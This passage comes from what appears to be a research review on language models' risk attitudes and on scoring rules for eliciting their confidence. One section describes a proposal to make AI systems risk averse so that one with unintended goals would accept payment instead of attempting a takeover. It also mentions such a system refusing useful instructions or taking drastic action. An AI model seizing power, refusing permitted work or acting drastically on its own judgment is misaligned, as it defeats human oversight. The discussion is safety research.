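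The models fell into two groups. Among the leading companies' models, those built for reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximizer. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had correlations below 0.5, and their choices often changed with the order or the framing. Neither group closely resembled people. Human choices correlated at only 0.14 with the maximizer's, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

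Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggested that mathematical training was the main difference between conversational and reasoning models. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model.

All the models moved away from expected value when they had to infer the odds from a list of past outcomes. The change was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. A model that states its confidence in a forecast or in its own answer also has to supply the probability itself. Risk-neutral choices between gambles with stated odds are therefore weak evidence that a model will be risk-neutral about its own uncertainty.

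Models look more cautious when they have no chance to reason. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, such as 5% and 10%. All twelve were risk averse, to different degrees. The investment setting may have contributed, since it also made otherwise risk-neutral models cautious in the Rethink Priorities tests.

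### Weak loss aversion

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found little loss aversion in models' choices. They offered nine models even-odds gambles over gains and losses of up to £12 and estimated how heavily losses counted relative to gains. The ratios ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. If the highest ratio carried over to Offerman and Palley's model, beliefs from 0.39 to 0.61 would all lead to reports of one half. A separate estimate for GPT-5 nano gave a range with an upper end of 1.04, which would narrow those beliefs to between 0.49 and 0.51.

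Most of the models' choices followed expected value. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the two options had equal expected value, most models usually took the sure amount. That preference could come from very slight risk aversion or from a tie-breaking rule. A tie-breaking rule wouldn't affect reports under a strictly proper scoring rule, because only one report has the best expected score.

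Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When models rated one outcome at a time, most rated gains as more intense than losses of the same size, the reverse of loss aversion. This difference largely disappeared when the models made choices, and the ratings didn't reliably explain those choices better than the amounts of money did. A model's ratings of how losses would feel are therefore a poor substitute for observing its choices.

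### How training after pretraining changes risk attitudes

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. Mathematical training has the opposite effect, which may help explain why capable models from different companies can differ so much in their risk attitudes.

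In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) asked whether any utility function describes the choices of models at different stages of training. They gave six small open models pairs of gambles and fitted many kinds of utility function to the models' choices. They then measured how well the best one predicted choices left out of the fitting, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

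| Model | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained only | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pretrained only | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Follows instructions | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Follows instructions | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Trained on mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trained to reason | 60% |

A personal finance questionnaire had rated all six models as having average risk tolerance, so it missed these differences. Wang and colleagues warn researchers to check how well a utility function fits before interpreting its shape. For the last model in the table, even the best function hardly improves on guessing, so there would be little reason to correct the model's reports with a fitted θ.

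The poor fit for the two models trained on mathematics or reasoning seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that such models maximize expected payoff. The gambles may explain part of the difference, because some of the pairs that Wang and colleagues used had equal expected values. A model that compares only expected values has no basis for choosing between two such options, so its choices could look random when researchers fit a utility function to them.

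### Preference or calculation habit

A model that consistently chooses the higher expected value might have a risk-neutral preference, or it might have learned to treat such questions as arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues favor the second explanation for many new models. In their tests of OpenAI models, early generations were closer to risk-neutral when the format made calculation easier, such as when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. Calculation also gives the same result however the question is worded, which would explain why models became more consistent and more risk-neutral at the same time.

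The models' written reasoning supports this account, though it may not reveal how a model actually decides. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and had two other models classify the explanations. Most of the older models could already calculate expected values, and they usually stated one even when something in the scenario led them to choose the option with the lower expected value. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among OpenAI responses that chose the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

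But calculation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about tokens but gave up 8% of the expected value when the gamble averaged $10 million, although the arithmetic is no harder. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models on three tasks and found that five of them kept nearly the same order from most to least cautious. A habit of calculating expected values wouldn't by itself produce stable differences between models.

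A clear rule produces steady choices, whether the rule is to maximize expected value or never to cross a threshold. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a bad result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Some models refused to risk it, and their certainty equivalents hardly moved when the researchers reworded the prompt. Risk-averse choices shifted much more in scenarios that didn't specify what a bad result would mean.

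Buchanan and Foster found that models making single-token choices ranked investments consistently and avoided options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that nobody should want, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. These changes mattered only when the model was close to indifferent. Reports under a scoring rule are more exposed to this problem, because reports near the best one have almost the same expected score.

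A habit of calculation could be enough to make a model report honestly. If the model uses its real belief to calculate the expected score of each report, and then gives the report with the highest expected score, it is honest whether or not it has any preference about risk. But this works only when the model does the calculation. Similarly, a θ estimated from choices made without reasoning may not apply when the model reasons.

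### The case for making models risk averse

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose deliberately making AI systems risk averse, as a safeguard in case a system turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system might try to seize power because it has little to lose. Developers could offer to pay it for cooperating, but a risk-neutral system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe. A sufficiently risk-averse system would accept far less.

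They recommend exponential utility over the system's total wealth and use a risk parameter of α = 0.01 per dollar as their main example. Utility then approaches a ceiling of 1 as wealth grows, so taking over everything is worth hardly more than having a thousand dollars. Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of success and failure leaves the system with nothing. If the system thinks it has a 51% chance of actually receiving a promised payment x, it prefers to cooperate when

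0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

An offer of $394 is enough. If the risk parameter is 10,000 times smaller, the offer must be about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable system.

Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. If the system could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, it would prefer theft to the 51% chance of $394 from cooperating once α exceeded about 0.07. At α = 0.01, it would cooperate.

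Thornley and MacAskill chose exponential utility partly because it simplifies training. The system's choices don't depend on its existing wealth or on unrelated future income, so a developer can tell which choice to reward without knowing either. They also argue that a system would have little reason to abandon this attitude on reflection. Many risk-averse agents would reject a favorable gamble on its own but accept a long series of them, whereas an agent with exponential utility that rejects one gamble also rejects any number of independent copies of it.

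One objection is that a powerful system might be almost certain a takeover would succeed. No payment would then be enough, because the system would have to consider payment even more likely than a successful takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit but expect less powerful systems to come first. They hope those systems would reveal their goals or help with safety research in return for payment. But a system that is too cautious might avoid deals as well as takeovers, because revealing unwanted goals is also risky.

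Risk aversion could also make a system less willing to follow useful instructions. Suppose it cares only about human welfare and receives an instruction that would probably do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible outcome. It might refuse, or even take drastic action to prevent that outcome, so Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare. They acknowledge that the training could also produce unwanted traits, such as general timidity, and recommend testing for them.

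Under the proposal, a scoring rule that pays real money would distort a model's reports more as the payments grow. With α = 0.01 per dollar and a belief of 0.8, the model would report 0.799 under a quadratic score that pays up to $1, 0.72 if it pays up to $100, and 0.56 if it pays up to $1,000. Small payments would therefore nearly remove the distortion, but they would not do so for a model with Opus 5's measured premiums.

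### How far trained risk aversion carries over

Developers can't safely rehearse a real takeover, so they would have to train on small gambles and hope the risk attitude extends to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this with hypothetical choices in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using α = 0.01 as the target, then tested it on amounts up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In these tests, a "Cooperate" option offered a better chance of a smaller prize.

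Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. The rate rose to about 70% after training it to imitate worked answers, and to 52% after training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering the model's internal activity while it answered, without changing its weights, raised the rate to 39%. Even with the best method, the model made the wrong choice about three times in ten. The effects were similar in four other models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attitude doesn't yet carry over consistently enough to serve as a safeguard.

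The model may also have learned how to answer a particular kind of question instead of a general attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared Zhang and colleagues' training methods with one that never used the test's format. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character, including the target utility function. They gave one copy of the model this description in its prompt and trained a second copy to respond the same way without it.

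The researchers then changed the format of the decisions, for example by requiring the model to act through a software tool or replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely". On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples. On two Gemma models, training on examples worked as well as character training or better. When the researchers removed the list of options and asked how much of a budget to risk, models trained on examples often answered in the form they had been trained to use and risked all of it.

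Character training had its own problems. It took effect much more easily in the Gemma models than in the Qwen models, and it made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. When Dhoot and colleagues gave it gambles close to the point where an agent with α = 0.01 would be indifferent, it took the safer option every time it should have gambled.

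Other methods offer finer control in a narrower setting. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion in its investment choices and came close to their targets. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose users can adjust how strongly it avoids rare, very bad responses without retraining it. This control concerns the quality of responses, not the model's attitude to payments. With payments, because of the failures outside the training format, the α a developer trained for may differ from the α that governs a model's reports. Anyone who wants to correct those reports would still have to measure the model's α under the scoring rule itself.

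## Whether models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt

A model's risk attitude can distort its reports only if the model responds to the points stated in the scoring rule. Researchers have tested whether models respond to them mainly with a simple rule that lets a model either answer a question or abstain. Small open models react strongly to the wording of this rule but hardly at all to the points. Larger models react more to the points in some tests, but less than the rule requires.

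### The threshold rule

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. The paper proposes that each question come with the rule introduced earlier, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for abstaining. A risk-neutral model then answers when its probability p of being right exceeds t.

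*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by the same researchers, expresses the rule as a penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

Proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold rules, a result for which Moon cites a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish. For example, Wu, Liu and colleagues derive the RLCR reward by averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An experiment with a single threshold therefore tests one component of a proper score.

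### How risk attitudes change the threshold

A model with exponential utility answers when p·u(1) exceeds u(t), so its threshold is

(1 − e^(−θt)) / (1 − e^(−θ))

| Risk parameter | Confidence needed at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 | At t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −1 (risk seeking) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| θ = 0 (risk neutral) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| θ = 1 (risk averse) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| θ = 2 (more risk averse) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

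The reward and penalty versions of the rule are equivalent only for a risk-neutral model. Scores span 1/(1 − t) points in the penalty version and 1 point in the reward version, which has the same effect as multiplying θ by 1/(1 − t). At t = 0.5 and θ = 2, the required confidence is 0.73 under the reward version and 0.88 under the penalty version.

Frequent abstention can mean either low confidence or risk aversion. If a model abstains at t = 0.5 whenever its answer has less than a 73% chance of being right, it may have accurate beliefs and θ = 2, or it may be risk neutral and underconfident. Testing more thresholds doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a suitable pattern of underconfidence would reproduce the whole bottom row of the table. Likewise, a model that answers too often may be overconfident or risk seeking.

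Raising t makes abstaining more attractive and doesn't change the points for answering. So whatever its risk attitude, a model that prefers more points to fewer, and whose beliefs don't depend on t, can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one.

Kalai and colleagues' wording makes risk attitudes harder to measure because it includes both the points for abstaining and an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being right is below t. A risk-averse model that followed this instruction would look risk neutral. Experiments that state only the points avoid this problem.

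### Small models respond to the wording, not the threshold

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four open model families. Moon gave them 500 short factual questions twice, once with the rule as Kalai and colleagues word it and once with the same rule plus a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the checkpoints abstained on average.

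| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that named abstention as a possible reply raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording also affected the rate more than the threshold did. Two paraphrases of the rule at t = 0.75 produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a prompt that permitted the model to say "I don't know" but stated no threshold produced 55%.

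Many individual decisions also broke the prediction that holds for every risk attitude. Without the extra line, the average checkpoint reversed itself on 13.5% of the questions, for example by answering at a higher threshold after declining at a lower one. For the released version of OLMo 3, the figure was 40%. Moon notes that random variation could cause some reversals and that the stated threshold might change a model's beliefs.

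With the extra line, the checkpoints abstained so often that their abstention rate could rise only a little. But four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in this format, and raising the threshold increased their abstention rate by at most 3.4 points.

Under exponential utility, strong risk aversion could explain how rarely the checkpoints answered at t = 0.5, but not how often they answered at t = 0.9. Moon estimated their chances of being right by asking them whether their own answers were true and recalibrating the resulting probabilities on questions with known answers. By these estimates, a risk-neutral model would have answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The checkpoints answered 7% at t = 0.5, as if they required a confidence between 0.75 and 0.9. Exponential utility can produce this result if θ is between about 2.2 and 4.4. But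 the same θ would require a confidence of at least 0.97 at t = 0.9, so the checkpoints should have answered fewer than 4% of the questions there, and they answered 8%.

Stating only the points didn't help OLMo 3 either. The model answered 40% of the questions when Moon set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point, 42% at 3 points and 46% at 4 points.

### Supplying the probability of being right

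A model might fail to follow the rule because it can't accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. On 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, stated a probability between 20% and 95% that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the model accepts the stated probability, underconfidence can't explain why it abstains, so the test separates beliefs from risk attitudes.

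Moon measured how much more likely the model was to give the answer at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9 when the stated probability was between 60% and 85%. In this range, the rule requires the model to give the answer at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.9. Moon then subtracted the same difference for probabilities of 20%, 40% and 95%, where the rule requires the same choice at both thresholds. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average score was 0.037.

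A model that complies fully scores 1 only if it is risk-neutral. At θ = 2, a model that applied its own thresholds perfectly would score only 0.17, because it would abstain at both thresholds when the stated probability was 60% or 70%, and would treat a stated 95% differently at the two thresholds. The fitted thresholds are therefore more informative than the score, since they show the stated probability at which a model is equally likely to answer and abstain.

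| Model | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral (theory) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| θ = 2 (theory) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Only the first two models' thresholds are easy to interpret, because OLMo 2's behavior hardly changed with the stated probability and Tulu 3's thresholds are below the lowest probability that Moon stated.

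OLMo 3 looks slightly risk averse at t = 0.5 and risk seeking at the higher thresholds. Under exponential utility, its thresholds imply θ = 0.4, −1.1 and −3.7. A more flexible utility function could fit all three, but only if going from 0.9 points to 1 were worth more than twice as much as going from 0.5 to 0.9. A simpler explanation is that the model adjusts too little when the threshold changes. Its decisions also changed gradually as the stated probability rose, whereas the rule requires a sharp switch.

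The probe works less well for models that don't rely fully on the probability they are given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave roughly equal weight to the stated probability and their own estimate, while OLMo 3 mostly used the stated one. When Moon ran a version that mentioned a quiz question without showing one, the average score rose to 0.18, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Some of these models can therefore compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but they do so much less when the prompt includes a real question and answer.

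### Penalties and rewards stated as points

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lack of response in larger models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Its test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, with a penalty for wrong answers that ranges up to 100 points. When the penalty is 100 points, a risk-neutral model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Yet the models rarely abstained at any penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

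Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either, so they didn't report higher confidence to justify answering. On these questions, when the penalty was at least 10 points, the ten models made the best choice between 12% and 62% of the time, judged by their own stated confidence. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

In theory, risk seeking can also make a model insensitive to large penalties. At θ = −0.69, gaining 1 point raises utility by more than losing any number of points lowers it. A model with this utility function would answer whenever its confidence was at least one half, no matter how large the penalty. But this explanation is unlikely because most models in the lottery experiments were close to risk neutral or risk averse.

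Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty. They gave GPT-5 mini factual questions and, whenever it abstained, made it give its best guess to see whether it would have been right. The table compares its decisions with the confidence a risk-neutral model would need to answer.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
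|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. Abstaining earned 40 points and answering earned at most 1, so no risk attitude that favors more points over fewer can explain this choice.

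Moon's models hardly responded to the reward for abstaining, which seems to conflict with this result. Moon interprets this to mean that whether a prompt rewards abstaining matters more than the size of the reward. Zong and colleagues also found that multiplying all the payments by the same factor left behavior nearly unchanged. This finding counts against constant absolute risk aversion, which would make a model more cautious as the payments grew. The finding fits risk neutrality and constant relative risk aversion, but it also fits a model whose behavior depends little on the numbers.

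Other parts of a prompt can influence a model as much as the points do. Zong and colleagues' full prompt also includes a request for a confidence and a list of principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It answered 76% when they removed the points, 68% when they removed the principles and only 25% when they removed the request for a confidence. Estimating θ from how often the model abstained would give a different value for each prompt, even though three of the four had the same points.

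Breaking the decision into steps seems to help. Moon describes a 2025 study by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues in which the most capable models of the time refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but their choices did not maximize their points. They chose better when the researchers had them answer, estimate their confidence and calculate the expected value in separate steps.

### Frontier models respond, but too little

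Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on 4,326 factual questions in February 2026. The table shows the models' average scores under the penalty version of the scale, where always abstaining earns 0. Moon's paper reproduces the scores for the two larger penalties.

| Model | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule stated | Penalty 3, rule stated | Penalty 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
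| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt raised all four models' scores at a penalty of 1, and the models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. But at the two higher penalties, all four would have scored better by never answering.

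Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. Risk seeking or an incomplete response to the threshold could also produce them, and the experiment did not measure the models' beliefs, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. The instruction also states the threshold, so a model might have followed it without considering the points.

Telling a model whether to abstain can have a much larger effect than changing the threshold. With no stated rule, GPT-5 mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, that share fell to 1.5%.

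Models can also abstain too much when the threshold is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues varied the minimum confidence at which models should answer. According to Moon, large models abstained more as this threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Low confidence, strong risk aversion or simply being offered the option to abstain could explain this.

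Moon's small models are a poor guide to how frontier models behave. On a similar set of factual questions, none of the four released models that Moon compared with the frontier models abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at 0.75. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold in the probe. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the probe, but its abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 points. Moon's main tests also used models that answer briefly, without long reasoning. Newer models calculate expected values more consistently when they choose between gambles, so they may follow a stated rule better than any of the models tested here.

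### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can have the model answer every question and then discard answers whose confidence is below the threshold, instead of asking the model to decide when to abstain. Wang and colleagues applied this method to the confidence that models stated on Humanity's Last Exam. They divided out the effect of penalty size and averaged the scores over penalties of at least 10 points. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but they still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining, because they were too confident in their wrong answers.

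Recalibration can correct overconfidence if the calibration questions resemble the ones the model will face. At t = 0.5, applying Moon's external threshold to recalibrated estimates earned 0.067 more points per question than letting the models decide with the extra line. When Moon recalibrated on general trivia and tested on questions that included many obscure facts, the external threshold at t = 0.75 did worse than both the models' own decisions and always abstaining.

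Training a model to apply the threshold itself was less reliable. Moon trained OLMo 3 at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an unseen threshold, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. After training at four thresholds, it did answer more at 0.3 than at 0.5. But when Moon added a request to keep replies short, the model answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, compared with 5% without the request.

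### Announcing a score for stated confidence

A prompt can also announce a score for the confidence itself. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models play 50 rounds of a game with four-choice questions. In each round, a model chose an answer, stated its confidence and received a logarithmic score. A confidence of 90% earned 55 points if the answer was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. A confidence of 99% earned 60 points or lost 187. They then put a record of the game before each new question.

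Four models were tested on three sets of questions. On average, the record alone reduced calibration error only from 0.311 to 0.279. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 0.166 without the record and 0.130 with it, so most of the improvement came from reasoning. The record also showed the models which answers had been wrong and whether they had been overconfident, so even its small effect may have come from this feedback rather than the score.

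In pilot experiments, Fang and colleagues also tried a rule under which a right answer gains as many points as a wrong answer loses at the same confidence. They describe this rule as strictly proper, but it isn't. If the gain or loss at stated confidence r is f(r), a model that believes it is right with probability p has an expected score of (2p − 1)f(r). When p is above one half, a model that maximized its score would exaggerate by stating the highest confidence allowed. Nevertheless, models that were already nearly calibrated behaved similarly under both rules.

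Risk aversion could also make the game appear to improve calibration. The two possible scores are equal at a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so risk aversion pulls reports toward 25%. With θ = 1 and the score in natural logarithms, a belief of 80% leads to a report of 54%. This shift could offset overconfident beliefs, as Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggested for human forecasters. Feedback about past mistakes can also lower reports. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to keep the feedback the same and change only the scoring rule.

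## Paying in lottery tickets

Risk attitudes distort reports because an ordinary score can pay many different amounts. The binarized scoring rule pays one fixed prize or nothing, and the report changes only the chance of winning. Anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of it, whatever their attitude to risk, so in theory everyone who wants it should report honestly. Experiments with people have given this theory mixed support, and when the rule is used to train language models, it corrects some distortions but not others.

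### From a score to a chance of winning

Suppose the prize is $8. The reporter states a probability r. Once the outcome is known, the person paying calculates the quadratic score, which is always between 0 and 1, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The reporter wins the $8 if the number is below the score, so a score of 0.96 gives a 96% chance of winning.

With belief p, the reporter's expected utility is

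u(0) + [u(8) − u(0)] × [p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0)]

The last bracket is the expected score. The utility function enters only through u(8) − u(0), which doesn't depend on the report and is positive for anyone who prefers $8 to nothing. Expected utility therefore rises linearly with the expected score, and the honest report maximizes both. The table shows the chances for a reporter with a belief of 0.8.

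| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.67 | 89.1% | 55.1% | 82.3% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A reporter with exponential utility and θ = 2 prefers to state 0.67 when the quadratic score is paid directly, because that report narrows the gap between the two payments. Under the binarized rule, the reporter gets either $8 or nothing, so no report can narrow the gap. But the incentive to be honest is weak. Reporting 0.67 instead of an honest 0.8 lowers the chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 14 cents. The loss is still (p − r)², as under the original score, so even a small competing motive can outweigh it.

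*Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) points out that the same conversion works for any bounded proper score, once it is rescaled linearly to lie between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so it can't be converted unless the person paying restricts the reports, for example to between 1% and 99%.

### What the rule still assumes

The proof combines uncertainty about whether the event will happen with uncertainty about how the draw will turn out. To see that 0.8 is the best report, the reporter has to multiply their own belief by the stated chances and add the results, which economists call reducing a compound lottery. Someone who instead treats percentage points of winning like money, and values each extra point less than the one before, would again report 0.67 instead of 0.8 if θ = 2 over the chances themselves.

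If people do combine the chances first, the rule works even for many who don't maximize expected utility. A person who weights probabilities still prefers a larger overall chance, because the weighting function rises with the probability. In Offerman and Palley's simple model of loss aversion, the reference point also rises with the overall chance. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) shows that the rule also works under the original version of prospect theory, provided that losing doesn't count as a gain. In that version, a consolation prize could spoil the incentive.

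The lottery removes the risk created by the score, but a reporter's existing stake in the event can still distort the report. Under exponential utility, an extra payment of Δ if the event happens multiplies the value of the prize in that outcome by e^(−θΔ). With θ = 1 and Δ = 1, the odds for a belief of 0.8 fall from 4 to 1.47, so the best report is 0.60.

### Karni's mechanism

In 2009 the economist Edi Karni published a different lottery rule, which others had suggested less formally. The reporter states r, and the person paying draws a number q between 0 and 1. If q is at most r, the reporter wins the prize if the event happens. If q is above r, the reporter wins the prize with probability q, whether or not the event happens.

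A reporter with a belief of 0.8 should want to bet on the event when q is below 0.8 and take the known chance when q is above it. Reporting 0.8 produces those choices. Reporting 0.67 makes no difference for most values of q, but if q is 0.7, the reporter gets a 70% chance of the prize instead of a bet they think has an 80% chance of winning.

The overall chance of winning is

r·p + (1 − r²)/2

because the reporter gets the bet with probability r, and the average contribution of the known chances above r is (1 − r²)/2. This can be rearranged as half the expected quadratic score plus p/2. The second part doesn't depend on the report, so Karni's mechanism has the same best report as the binarized quadratic score. Its incentive is half as strong, however. At a belief of 0.8, an honest report wins with chance 0.82 and a report of 0.67 with chance 0.812.

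Karni's mechanism requires less of the reporter than the binarized quadratic score does. In one version, the reporter sees a list of 100 rows. Each row offers a choice between getting the prize if the event happens and getting a known chance of the prize, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. One row is then picked at random, and the reporter gets the option they chose in that row. Healy shows that the reporter only has to prefer getting the better option in each row, and doesn't have to average over the rows as the binarized quadratic score requires. If a reporter fails to combine the chances correctly, some rescaled version of that score will lead them to misreport.

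The same mechanism appears without the lottery in research on language models. In Wu, Liu and colleagues' derivation of the RLCR reward, users' varying confidence thresholds serve as q. Adding 1 to that reward and halving the result gives exactly the chance of winning under Karni's mechanism.

### What fixed payments can reveal

The draw is necessary because no rule with fixed payments can elicit a probability when the reporter's risk attitude is unknown, as Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*. The payment depends on a single observation, the outcome, but the payer knows neither the reporter's belief nor their utility function.

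Nicolas Lambert characterized the rules that do work for every risk attitude in 2011. Fixed payments can meet that standard only if they ask for much less than a probability, namely which of two outcomes the reporter thinks likelier. A short argument shows why. Suppose a reporter chooses between two fixed payment schemes, A and B. A pays more if the event happens (a₁ instead of b₁), and B pays more if it doesn't (b₀ instead of a₀). The reporter is indifferent when

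p·[u(a₁) − u(b₁)] = (1 − p)·[u(b₀) − u(a₀)]

The belief at which they switch is the same under every utility function only if the two differences in utility are always in the same ratio. A utility function can be steep over one range of payments and flat over another, so the ratio stays constant only if both differences cover the same range, from the same low payment to the same high one. The ratio is then 1, and they switch at a belief of one half. A longer menu doesn't help, because every switch between neighboring options would also have to come at one half.

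Healy illustrates this with a choice between a bet that pays $100 if an event happens and one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Whatever their risk attitude, people choose the side they think is more likely. Adding a sure $75 to the menu would reveal more about the beliefs of people known to be risk neutral, who take it at any belief between 0.25 and 0.75. But with exponential utility and money measured in units of $100, a risk-averse person with θ = 1 takes it between 0.17 and 0.83, and a risk-seeking person with θ = −1 takes it only between 0.35 and 0.65. Someone who takes the $75 may be risk averse with a belief of 0.8 or risk neutral with a belief of 0.7. Replacing the sure $75 with a 75% chance of $100 would move the boundaries back to 0.25 and 0.75 for everyone.

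### How the method developed

The statistician Cedric Smith described payment in lottery tickets in 1961. Schlag and van der Weele note that Smith said he had adapted the idea from Savage's 1954 book, while Savage credited it to Smith in 1971. In a 1979 bargaining experiment, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf became the first to use the method to make participants behave as if they were risk neutral. Franklin Allen proposed a version for eliciting probabilities in 1987, and Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page used a randomized quadratic score in an experiment published in 1990.

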